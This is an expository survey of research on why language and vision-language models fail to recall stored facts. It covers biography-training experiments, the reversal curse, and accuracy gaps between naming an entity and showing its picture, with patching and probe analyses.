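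In the basic version, the model reads one biography of Anya many times, always in this order and with her name only at the start. When it has to predict "Meta Platforms", it can draw on her name, birth date, home town, university and major. Training rewards any combination of these that gives the right token, so the model never has to make the prediction from her name alone.

Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it the same kinds of question about the other half. A model with 124 million parameters got 9.7% right, although it had predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies more than 99% of the time. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the biographies gave these straight after the name. It averaged about 5% on the other five attributes, whereas always answering "New York" would have scored 13.7% on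 place of work. A model with 682 million parameters that had read the biographies 1,350 times also failed.

Calderon and colleagues test whether a model has stored a fact by giving it the text that comes before the missing fact. By that test, this model has stored Anya's employer. It is also close to the radical case in the literature on inert knowledge, where a person's knowledge stays tied to the situation where they learned it.

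Probes showed that the basic training had not attached the employer to the person's name. As the model read a biography, one probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy reached almost 100%. The model also failed to answer questions about a person's employer, even though they contain words about a job, so the late jump can't be explained by the model simply waiting for such words before looking up the employer. A second probe, which was given only the person's name, succeeded or failed largely in step with the model's answers.

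Changing the biographies changed this:

| Biographies of each person in training | Right answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in shuffled order | 96.6% |

When "Meta Platforms" sometimes comes before MIT and sometimes after it, the person's name becomes a more dependable cue than the earlier sentences. After the model was trained on five shuffled wordings, the first probe could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography stated any of them. In a similar set-up, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) confirmed that shuffling the order is critical and that some variety of wording is necessary.

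A model can learn to use a fact about a person without seeing varied text about that person. Adding five varied biographies for each of 100,000 "celebrities" raised accuracy on people with only one biography from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model had apparently learned to attach attributes to names in general. The added text had to be similar in form, and a general collection of encyclopedia articles and books did not help. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also raised accuracy on the other half, to 86.6% even with one biography each, but fine-tuning on the same kind of questions afterwards did not work.

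### When the question changes the task

In Part 3.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) started with a model that had learned the facts well from five shuffled biographies per person. They trained it on new kinds of questions about up to 50,000 people, then tested it on questions about other people. They ranked majors by an arbitrary "luckiness" score invented for the experiment.

| Question | Accuracy | Guessing |
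|---|---|---|
| What did Anya study? | 98% | about 1% |
| Was Anya born in an even month? | 95.3% | 50% |
| Does Anya's major rank above Sabrina's? | 53.9% | 50.5% |
| The same question, after the model writes down both majors | 99.6% | 50.5% |
| Who has all of these attributes? | Near 0% | Under 1% |

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot efficiently learn even one step of reasoning about a stored fact unless they write the fact down first. The model did learn to answer the month question, but slowly for a rule about only 12 months. It reached 75.9% after training on 10,000 people and 95.3% after 50,000. With 100 majors to rank, it learned almost nothing, and in a larger version of the experiment with 2.5 million examples, the model barely beat guessing.

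Here the name does lead to the major, so these failures have a different cause from those in the basic biographies. A possible reason, based on the standard account, is that the major reaches the last token only in later layers, leaving few layers to compare it with another major. Once the model has written "Communications", the word passes through every layer, so more layers are available for the comparison. Allen-Zhu and Li did not trace the layers to check this.

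A model can struggle to give one part of an answer by itself, even when it can give the whole answer. Some models that could give a full birth date failed to give just the year. In the training text, the year always followed the month and day, so the models had learned to produce it after them.

### Facts that work in one direction

For the last question in the table, the model must name a person from their attributes. It fails even when the question lists every attribute and the model has to give only the first name. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the name.

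In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same failure in a much larger model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. They wrote 30 facts with the name always first and 30 with the description always first, and included 30 paraphrases of each fact.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
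|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a model had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, the right name was no more probable than a random one. This is stronger evidence than a wrong answer, because a model that answers wrongly may still give the right name a higher probability than a random one. The paraphrases didn't help because they all kept the original order. Adding other facts that appeared in both orders didn't help either. But models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so they do understand what the sentence implies.

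Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. When given a celebrity, it named the parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The second set of questions covered only the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first, so the fairer comparison is 100% with 33%. But the training data was unknown, and celebrities' parents probably appear mostly in texts about their children.

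The usual explanation is that training to predict the next token on "A is B" teaches a model to produce B after A but not A after B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this against the alternative that models misunderstand inverse relations, such as parent and child. It found that word order was responsible and that training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal. The type of training also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which was trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

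Such a fix does not necessarily link the two directions of a fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, taught models many facts in both directions and some in only one. After ordinary next-token training, accuracy was near 0% on questions that asked for the missing direction. They then showed Gemma 3 4B each sentence with parts blanked out, followed by the complete sentence. This raised accuracy to 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on nonsense words. When they always left the entity that the reverse question asks for visible, accuracy went back to 0%. The model could answer in reverse only if training had made it predict that entity from the rest of the sentence.

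Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the hidden states for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a probe could not tell whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. This suggests that the model stores a fact and its reverse separately. However, the distance measurements covered only 20 facts, and the probe would have missed a nonlinear connection.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model to fill gaps in their set of biographies. It often failed even on forward questions when the answer had several words, because it had learned to predict "Platforms" from "Meta" instead of linking the company's full name to the employee.

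### What a bad index is

A question reaches a stored fact when its words produce a hidden state that matches the fact's key, early enough for later attention layers to retrieve the result. If the question produces a different hidden state, the lookup fails. In the basic biographies, the key for "Meta Platforms" depends on the sentences that came before it, so a question containing only Anya's name does not produce a matching hidden state. In the reversal experiments, the model has a key that leads from the name to the description, but none that leads back to the name.

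Fragmented representation also has support, in the narrow sense that models seem to store the two directions of a fact separately. None of these experiments tests the broader claim that a model can know a writer's name and her book without connecting them. A bad index is also a different problem from the trouble with ranking majors, where the model looks up the facts successfully but fails to use them.

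A recall failure can be fixed by changing the original training data. The model had stored Anya's employer, but fine-tuning it on questions about 50,000 other people did not make the fact usable, whereas rewriting the training text did. This complicates the advice that missing facts call for more training data while recall failures call for better use of what a model has.

No one knows how many of a frontier model's recall failures arise this way. Allen-Zhu and Li trained tiny models on uniform text, repeated hundreds of times. A frontier model's training data describes well-known entities in many wordings and in both orders, and it includes many questions and answers. The celebrity experiment suggests that such data also helps a model recall facts about people described only once. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly answers most reverse questions about its stored facts, whereas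 the models in the reversal experiments scored near zero. GPT-5 may have been trained on those facts in both orders, or it may have a more flexible way of finding them.

Rare facts are the most likely to be badly indexed. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the curse persists even when a model is trained on the whole internet, because word frequencies are so uneven. Many facts presumably appear too rarely to be stated in both orders. Researchers could test this directly on a model with published training data by counting the wordings and orders in which each fact appears. They could then check whether, among facts that appear equally often, recall fails more for those with less variety.

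## Why a picture may fail to bring up a fact that a name does

When a question names its subject, a language model's early layers usually look up facts about it from the name. With a photograph, the model must first recognize the subject and then look up the facts, all in one pass through a fixed number of layers. If recognition takes half the layers, the model may not identify the subject until after the layers that would have looked up the facts. Venhoff and colleagues call this the two-hop problem and give the most detailed evidence for it. Two other studies measured how much accuracy falls when a picture replaces a name and looked for the cause in the hidden states.

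### The same question by name and by picture

For *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built the PopVQA dataset from 15,395 pictures of popular entities. Nearly two-thirds are celebrities, and the rest are landmarks, paintings and logos. Each entity has at least two questions, and each question has two versions. One version names the entity, as in "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?", and the other shows his photograph and asks for the spouse of the person in it. The researchers first asked each model to name the subject of every picture and kept only the entities it named correctly.

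| Model | Entities recognised | Right by name | Right from picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

The same multimodal model answers both versions, so the drop cannot come from facts it lost while training on pictures. When asked to name a relative of the person in the picture, models often named the pictured person instead. Cohen and colleagues think the models had identified the person but had too few layers left to find the relative. A few pictures narrowed the gap slightly by hinting at the answer, for instance when a French team shirt suggested that an athlete speaks French.

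Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, filtered their questions more strictly. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on pictures of landmarks, dishes, everyday things and handwritten digits. A question stayed in a model's test only if the model recognised the picture and answered correctly when given both the picture and the name. The researchers also removed questions that the model could answer without the name, from a meaningless picture such as random pixels. On the remaining questions, the models' accuracy averaged 84.7% with the name and a meaningless picture, and 42.1% with the real picture and no name.

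These filters make the gap look larger than it would be on ordinary questions. One selects questions that the model can answer in the named wording, which gives that wording an advantage in the final test. The other removes lucky guesses in the picture wording only. The average also includes sums such as "the digit in the image + 17", which test arithmetic on a recognised digit rather than recall of a stored fact about an entity. Accuracy on these sums fell from 98.7% to 31.3%.

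### When the identity leaves the picture

Cohen and colleagues used patching to find where in the model information about an entity's identity moves from the picture's tokens to later tokens. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs of pictures, such as LeBron James and the Spotify logo, and copied the hidden states at the picture's tokens from one run into the other. When they patched at any layer up to 14, the model always named the patched-in entity. From about layer 20 of 32, it mostly named the original entity, because the information had already reached the later tokens. The switch came at layer 17 in LLaVA-MORE with the SigLIP encoder and at layer 24 with CLIP.

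The model can sometimes recognise the entity without all those layers. In a second experiment, the researchers froze the hidden states at the picture's tokens from the first layer until layer 20. LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP still named almost half of the entities that it normally recognised, and the CLIP version named over 30%. The vision encoder had already supplied enough information to identify those entities, but the language model used it late. LLaVA-1.5-7B depended more on its language model's layers.

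Ashok and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice and measured the probability of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model's eventual choice at each layer. Right answers gained most of their probability in layers 15 to 25, while wrong answers tended to gain it later. A probe on the layer 20 hidden state predicted whether the model would fail. Its accuracy was 93% to 99% on the four kinds of pictures, compared with 53% to 81% for always predicting the more common outcome. On OKVQA, a separate set of questions about pictures, the probe's accuracy was only 64%.

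Late recognition would produce a late build-up, but a model with no good candidate might also settle on its answer late. Ashok and colleagues did not change the hidden states to see whether the answers changed, so their result can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Fourteen models compared

Venhoff and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 questions about the entities in them, such as who invented the thing shown. Each multimodal model answered questions until it had 1,000 whose pictures it recognised. For the adapter and cross-attention models, the original text-only language model (the backbone) answered the same questions with the entity's name in place of the picture. The native models have no separate backbone. The last two columns of the table come from a second run, with a prompt to think before answering.

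| Model | Type | Name | Picture | Name, with thinking | Picture, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Adapter | 41% | 24% | 45% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
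| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Native | 75% | 71% | 79% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Native | 66% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Native | 46% | 46% | 53% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Native | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% | 42% | 40% |

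When they answered without thinking, 11 of the 14 models did worse from pictures than from names, but the size of the drop varied. The four LLaVA models lost 11 to 18 points, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o lost two to four. With 1,000 questions, two independent scores could differ by up to about four points by chance. The margin here is probably narrower because both scores come from the same questions, but the small drops are still weak evidence on their own.

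GPT-4o's four-point loss is hard to reconcile with the result of Ashok and colleagues, who report that accuracy fell by more than 50% in every model, including GPT-4o. Using only questions that a model can answer by name, as they did, is not enough to explain the difference. Out of every 100 questions in the newer benchmark, GPT-4o got 77 right by name and 73 right from the picture, so it got at least 50 right both ways. That is 65% of those it could answer by name, so its accuracy on them fell by at most 35%, and probably by much less. Removing guessable questions may explain more of the difference, and so may the pictures, some of which come from CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny, blurry images.

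### The missing early look-up

To find where recall goes wrong, Venhoff and colleagues compared three LLaVA models that had large gaps with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had almost none. Patching every sublayer at every token would take a very large number of runs, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of all those patches at once. For each model and its backbone, they took 100 questions that it answered correctly and did the following:

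1. They ran the model normally and recorded the output of every attention and MLP sublayer.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the input for the entity, which means the name's tokens for the backbone and the picture's tokens for the multimodal model. They set the noise high enough to produce wrong answers without wrecking the output.
3. They measured how far the noise had moved the model's probabilities for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

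 L = D_KL(p_normal ‖ p_noisy)

4. They calculated the gradient of L, which gives the rate at which L changes as each number in a sublayer's noisy output changes.
5. They multiplied each gradient by the difference between the normal and noisy outputs and added up the results. For a sublayer's output H at token t, with d running over the numbers in that output, the score is

 a(t) = | Σ_d (∂L/∂H_noisy(t,d)) × (H_normal(t,d) − H_noisy(t,d)) |

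If L falls by 0.3 for each one-unit rise in one of these numbers, and the number was 2 units higher in the normal run, restoring it should reduce L by about 0.6. A sublayer with a high total matters for the answer. The estimate assumes that L changes at a constant rate, and because the formula takes the absolute value, a sublayer could also have a high total because restoring its numbers would raise L.

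In all the text-only backbones, the two important sites were the early layers at the entity's name and the middle-to-late layers at the last token, which matches the standard account of recall. When the entity came as a picture, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the same two sites, but only the later one was active in the LLaVA models.

Venhoff and colleagues found a likely reason using probes. They showed the five models 2,500 pictures from 50 ImageNet categories, each with a question, and trained a probe at every layer to predict the category from the hidden states at the question's tokens. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply from the middle onwards, while in Gemma and Qwen they did well from the start.

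These probes read the question's tokens, not the picture's, so they show when the identity reaches the question, which may be later than when it first appears in the model. The freezing experiment suggests that this matters for LLaVA-MORE, where the identity of many entities was available at the picture's tokens from the first layer. In such cases it would be misleading to call the delay "late recognition", because the identity was available early and only its transfer to the question's tokens was late.

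### Supplying what the early layers missed

If the early MLP sublayers fail to retrieve the facts, supplying the missing output should help. For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that the model had answered wrongly and its backbone had answered correctly. They recorded the outputs of the backbone's early MLP sublayers at the entity's name and patched them into the multimodal model. A picture has no token that corresponds to the name, so they used gradients to choose the position where the patch would most favour the backbone's answer.

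This corrected 35% of the answers on average, while patching the same outputs into random positions corrected 16%. A third method, back-patching, corrected 13%. It runs the model once, takes the hidden states at the picture's tokens from later layers, and puts them into earlier layers on a second run, so the early layers receive a more fully processed picture.

The first result is good evidence that these outputs contain something the LLaVA models lack, though the comparison with random positions exaggerates how much the right position matters. The backbone's answer to these questions is always correct, so the method chooses a position that favours the correct answer. Venhoff and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and reported the best. A useful control would be to patch in outputs for a different entity, again at the position that most favours the correct answer.

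The patch can also supply the fact itself, rather than just identifying the subject early enough for the multimodal model to look the fact up. After the backbone's early MLP sublayers have processed "Perito Moreno Glacier", their outputs may already contain "Argentina". Even with the patch, 65% of the answers stayed wrong. Back-patching tests the timing more directly, and it did no better than the random positions.

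Other attempts at back-patching have also done little for this kind of question. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three models and five tasks. It closed 32% of the gap between pictures and text on average, mostly because of tasks such as judging the mood of a scene. For facts about people and landmarks, accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, or 6% to 13% of the gap. In Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3, the same procedure helped more with names than with pictures for over half of the layer choices, so the small improvement may have come from extra computation. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reports a related test on written words shown as pictures, in which no combination of layers raised accuracy.

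Back-patching could fail even if late recognition is the cause, because early layers never receive hidden states from later layers in training and may be unable to use them. The poor results therefore weaken this explanation but do not rule it out.

### Writing the name first

Thinking lets a model write the entity's name before it answers. If late recognition causes the accuracy gap between pictures and names, thinking should raise accuracy more for pictures. It did in 11 of the 14 models. Pixtral-Large's gap shrank from 12 points to one, and GPT-4o's disappeared.

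The models with the largest gaps fit the prediction worst. LLaVA-MORE gained five points on both versions, so its gap stayed at 18. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse at the picture version, and its gap grew from 11 points to 17. Venhoff and colleagues note that thinking often made this model's responses less structured. Only LLaVA-1.5-13B behaved roughly as expected, with its gap falling from 16 points to eight.

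Writing the right name would not recover any facts that the LLaVA models lost in training on pictures. But such losses can explain only part of the failure, because the LLaVA-MORE models that Cohen and colleagues tested scored 16 to 18 points lower with pictures than with names.

With thinking, Pixtral-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and both Gemma models ended up three to eight points more accurate from pictures than from names, although removing a delay should at most make the two equal. But the prompts differed. For pictures, the model had to describe the image and identify the entity in three or four sentences, while for names it wrote two or three sentences of background. Pictures can also contain clues to the answer, and Qwen's training on pictures may have taught it facts that its backbone never learned.

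### How much late recognition explains

If late recognition causes the gap, the gap should also be smaller for entities that a model recognizes early, because more layers remain for recall. To test this on the two LLaVA-MORE models, Cohen and colleagues divided entities into those that a model could identify with its picture tokens frozen from one of the first five layers and those that needed more processing.

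| Model and group | Right by name | Right from picture | Drop in points | Drop as share of name score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 | 41% |
| CLIP, late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 | 45% |
| SigLIP, early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 | 44% |
| SigLIP, late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 | 50% |

The gap between name and picture scores was larger in points for the early group, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that the models did not make use of the early identification. But the models also knew more about these entities, so their scores had further to fall. As a share of the name score, the loss was slightly smaller for the early group, as late recognition predicts. The difference is small on both measures. Having the identity in the picture's tokens early does not seem to help much if the model cannot use it there.

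Nikankin and colleagues found a similar problem by comparing circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's parts, here single MLP neurons and attention heads, that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task. Circuits for the picture and text versions of a task shared only 18% of their parts on average. Even so, when the researchers swapped the parts that process the question or produce the answer between the two circuits, performance dropped only slightly. When they swapped the parts that process the picture or its text equivalent, performance fell to the level obtained with randomly chosen parts. The problem therefore seems to arise while the model is processing the picture, before it deals with the question.

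Gemma 3 12B answered 80.7% of Nikankin and colleagues' factual questions correctly when given names and 66.5% when given pictures, but Venhoff and colleagues found no gap for the same model. Nikankin and colleagues did not first check whether the model recognised each entity, and they used different sets of entities for the two versions. Much of their 14-point gap may come from failures of recognition, which is why it matters to remove pictures that a model misrecognises.

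The gaps are largest in adapter models such as LLaVA, which add a fairly small amount of training on pictures to a finished language model. Qwen2.5-VL is also an adapter model, but its developers trained it on more than 4 trillion tokens of multimodal data, and it has little or no gap. The amount of training on pictures seems to matter more than whether a model has an adapter. Native models had gaps of at most four points.

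*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that a multimodal model can fail to recognise a concept that its vision encoder and language model both know, if the concept is absent from the data that pairs pictures with text. On this account, failures should vary between entities depending on what was in that data, whereas late recognition predicts a weakness across most entities in a given model. The argument concerns recognition, so it does not directly explain gaps that remain after researchers discard misrecognised pictures. Comparing those gaps for entities that were common and rare in the paired data would show whether the argument extends to recall.

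Newer models have not closed the gap entirely. On two sets of questions in *GraphSeer* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B got 6% and 11% right from photographs, compared with 8% and 14% when the question named the entity. It could name the entity in only 35% and 47% of the photographs, so failures of recognition could account for the whole difference. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes 76.3% of the errors of four thinking models to misrecognition. Naming the entity corrected 84.9% of those errors.

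### When picture, prompt and stored fact disagree

A picture can also prevent recall when the question names the entity, so that the model doesn't need to recognise it. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models everyday things in the wrong colours, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. The models answered 92% to 96% of these questions correctly with normally coloured pictures and 18% to 56% with recoloured ones, because they tended to report the colour in the picture. The models had stored the usual colours, so these errors are recall failures, but late recognition cannot be the cause.

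Patching showed that the colour in the picture began to influence the answer in earlier layers than the stored colour did. When a model answered with the stored colour, it depended on 2.5% to 4.8% of its attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network. Switching these heads off changed 68% to 96% of those answers to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of answers when the question asked about the colour shown. The models thus reported the colour in the picture by default, and gave the stored colour only if these heads added it.

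The opposite error also occurs. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, use the example of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, which a model may call a parrot. Across 11 open models, the answer matched the picture in 64% to 82% of such conflicts. They describe the outcome with the equation

log-odds that the picture wins = a × log(clarity of the picture) − b × (strength of the expectation) + c

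where they measure the strength of the expectation by the model's preference for "parrot" when it has no picture. Blurring the picture made "parrot" more likely, and so did a stronger expectation. Both effects were clear in ten of the 11 models. Together, though, they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation, so the equation is of little use for predicting a single answer. Clearer pictures also had more influence in three frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

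Vankadaru and DuTell also traced when the evidence for "eagle" moves from the picture's tokens to the position where the model produces its answer. This happened 53% to 74% of the way through the network, and the route was the same when the picture matched the expectation. It happened at 59% in Gemma 3 12B and 73% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two models that recalled facts from pictures almost as well as from names, so a model can recall facts well even if the evidence reaches the answer position late. These models may look up facts at the picture's tokens before anything moves, which would explain why attribution patching found an active early site there.

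Text in the prompt can compete with both the picture and the stored fact. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models stop correcting a wrong number in the prompt as the number of objects in the picture rises. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the entity by name or by picture. They kept only entities that the model recognised and facts that it could recall without the false statement.

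The models followed the false statement more often when the question used a name instead of a picture. Gemma 3 12B gave the stored country for 2% of named buildings and 83% of pictured ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the stored artist for 4% of named artworks and 52% of pictured ones. The difference was small or absent for celebrities' birth years in most models, and for almost every kind of fact in Gemma 3 27B. Thinking did not reliably remove the difference, and gaps of 16 to 31 points remained in the three models that Paraselli and colleagues tested.

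The researchers attribute the difference to when the model recognises the subject. With a name, early attention links "Eiffel Tower" in the question to the false statement, which suppresses the look-up of the stored fact in the MLP sublayers. When they blocked that attention, stored answers became much more likely, mainly through those sublayers. With a picture, blocking it made little difference, apparently because the model had not connected the picture with the statement in time to suppress the look-up. Back-patching hidden states from later layers into the first layer reduced the share of stored answers towards the level for names. But that share would also fall if the patch simply damaged the look-up, so this result supports the timing explanation less strongly than it appears to.

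In this experiment, slow recognition leads to more recall of stored facts, whereas in the LLaVA models it supposedly leads to less. The two claims also seem to conflict over Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Paraselli and colleagues count both as slow to recognise pictures, but Venhoff and colleagues could use probes to decode the identity from the models' earliest layers.

Both findings could be right if the early hidden states contain enough to look up a fact but are not yet close enough to the name for the model to match them with text. Another experiment by Paraselli and colleagues supports this. They replaced the name in the false statement with a photograph and the words "the entity pictured". When the question used the same photograph, the models followed the false statement almost as often as they did with names. They followed it less often when the question used a different photograph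 of the same entity, although the choice of photograph should not matter to a model that has fully identified the entity in both.

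## How often models fail at recognising and how often at recalling

Venhoff and colleagues and Ashok and colleagues discarded pictures that a model failed to recognise, so their tests cannot show how often failed recall causes wrong answers to ordinary questions about pictures. Two studies from 2026 included recognition failures and sorted the wrong answers by cause, but their results differ. In one, models usually recognised the entity and then got the fact wrong, whereas in the other, about three-quarters of the wrong answers began with the model misidentifying the entity.

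### Sorting errors with a series of tests

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, all without thinking. They took 4,863 questions from PopVQA, the dataset by Cohen and colleagues, and 2,116 from a collection about plants and animals. Each question goes through a decision tree:

1. **Does the model recognise the entity?** The model sees the picture and answers four yes/no questions. One contains the right name, as in "Is this Mukden Palace?", and three contain random names from the same category. The model passes if it says yes to the right name and no to the other three. If it fails, the outcome is "unknown entity".
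2. **Does it answer the original question correctly?** If so, the outcome is "success".
3. **Does it answer correctly when the question names the entity?** The picture stays in the prompt. A right answer now makes the outcome "unrecallable fact", and another wrong one makes it "unknown fact".

For example, one model was shown a photograph of Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, and answered that the building was in Beijing. When asked whether the picture showed Mukden Palace, it answered no and named the Forbidden City, so the outcome counts as "unknown entity".

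The table gives the range across the four models, as shares of all questions, including those that the models answered correctly.

| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, paintings, logos | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Success | At most 34.9% | At most 20.8% |

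"Unknown fact" is the largest class of failure on both sets, but a fact with this label may still be in the weights. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often failed to recall stored facts even from text questions, so the smaller Gemma 3 12B may well have stored many of the facts that it failed to give here. Vo and colleagues warn that their labels describe behaviour under the tests and do not prove whether a fact is in the weights.

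### Reading the model's thinking

Min and colleagues studied four newer models that think before they answer: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. They used 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, a benchmark that refers to each entity only through a picture. For every wrong answer, another language model read the thinking and judged which entity the model had settled on. In 76.3% of the errors, this was a different entity from the one in the picture, and Min and colleagues attributed these errors to misrecognition. When they asked the same questions with the entity's name in place of the picture, the models corrected 84.9% of these errors.

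Multiplying the two averages gives a rough breakdown of the errors. In about 65%, the model misidentified the entity but could give the fact when told the name. In about 12%, it misidentified the entity and could not give the fact even when told the name. In the remaining 24%, it either identified the entity correctly or settled on no entity. In some of these cases the model will have lacked the fact, and in others it will have failed to recall it, so recall failures after correct recognition make up at most 24% of the errors.

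However, a wrong entity in a model's thinking is not always the reason for its wrong answer. Min and colleagues also asked Qwen3.5-9B to name the entity in each ViQuAE picture. It named 41.6% of the entities correctly but answered 55.9% of the original questions about the same pictures correctly. So it must have answered at least 14% of the questions correctly without being able to name the entity reliably, perhaps because the wording of the question narrowed down the answer. To try to exclude such questions, Vo and colleagues replaced each picture with a blank white one and removed the question if any of their models still answered correctly.

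### One error with two labels

The two studies also mean different things by recognition. Another of Vo and colleagues' pictures shows a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia. When asked where the insect was native to, a model answered "The East Coast of North America", but it said yes when asked whether the insect was a pale tussock moth.

Suppose this model would have called the moth a hickory tussock moth, a North American species, if asked to name it. Its original answer would then have been reasonable for that species. Suppose also that it answers "Europe and Asia" once the question contains the right name. In the decision tree, the model has confirmed the right name, so the error is an unrecallable fact if the model also rejects the three wrong ones. Min and colleagues would have counted the same error as a misrecognition if the model had written "hickory tussock moth"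 in its thinking. The two studies would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions from the same observation, that the right name corrects the answer.

A model can easily pass the yes/no test with only a vague idea of what the picture shows. The three wrong names for an insect are drawn at random from other insects, so they might be those of a beetle, a cricket and a dragonfly. A model that can see only that the picture shows a moth would reject all three and accept the only moth name. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass the test for an entity it represents too coarsely to answer the question. They chose the test because open answers are hard to mark when they contain aliases, partial names or broader categories.

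Other results suggest that models confirm names much more often than they produce them. In *GraphSeer*, Qwen3.5-27B named the entity in fewer than half of the photographs on two benchmarks, but said yes to the right name for 89% of the photographs on a third. The comparison is limited because the photographs were different and the yes-or-no test included no wrong names, so a habit of saying yes would raise the score. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ground Then Rank*, report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified entities much more accurately by choosing from a list of candidate names than by naming them unaided. They compare this to the tip-of-the-tongue state and conclude that the models have usable knowledge of the entity that an open question fails to bring out. But a model can also choose correctly from a list by ruling out the other names, an objection that Tulving and Pearlstone raised to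 recognition tests for people.

A question such as "Where is this insect native to?" doesn't give the model a name to confirm, so the naming test is closer to what the model has to do to answer it. The yes/no test is better for finding out whether the model has learned anything about what the entity looks like.

### What the percentages are shares of

The 76.3% from Min and colleagues is a share of wrong answers, while the percentages from Vo and colleagues are shares of all questions. Counting only wrong answers raises Vo and colleagues' share for unknown entities to at most about 31%. The figure from Min and colleagues can also be converted to a share of all questions. Qwen3.5-9B got 44% of the ViQuAE questions wrong, and if it misrecognised the entity in 76.3% of those errors, the average for the four models, then it did so on about 34% of all questions. This is still more than the 6%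 to 26% for unknown entities in the decision tree, so the different denominators explain only part of the disagreement.

Thinking probably explains some of the rest. A model that first writes the right name avoids many recall errors, but one that writes the wrong name gains much less. If a model makes 20 recognition errors, 20 recall errors and 10 errors from missing facts, recognition accounts for 40% of the total. If thinking then corrects 15 of the recall errors and nothing else, that share rises to 57%, even though the model is no worse at recognition.

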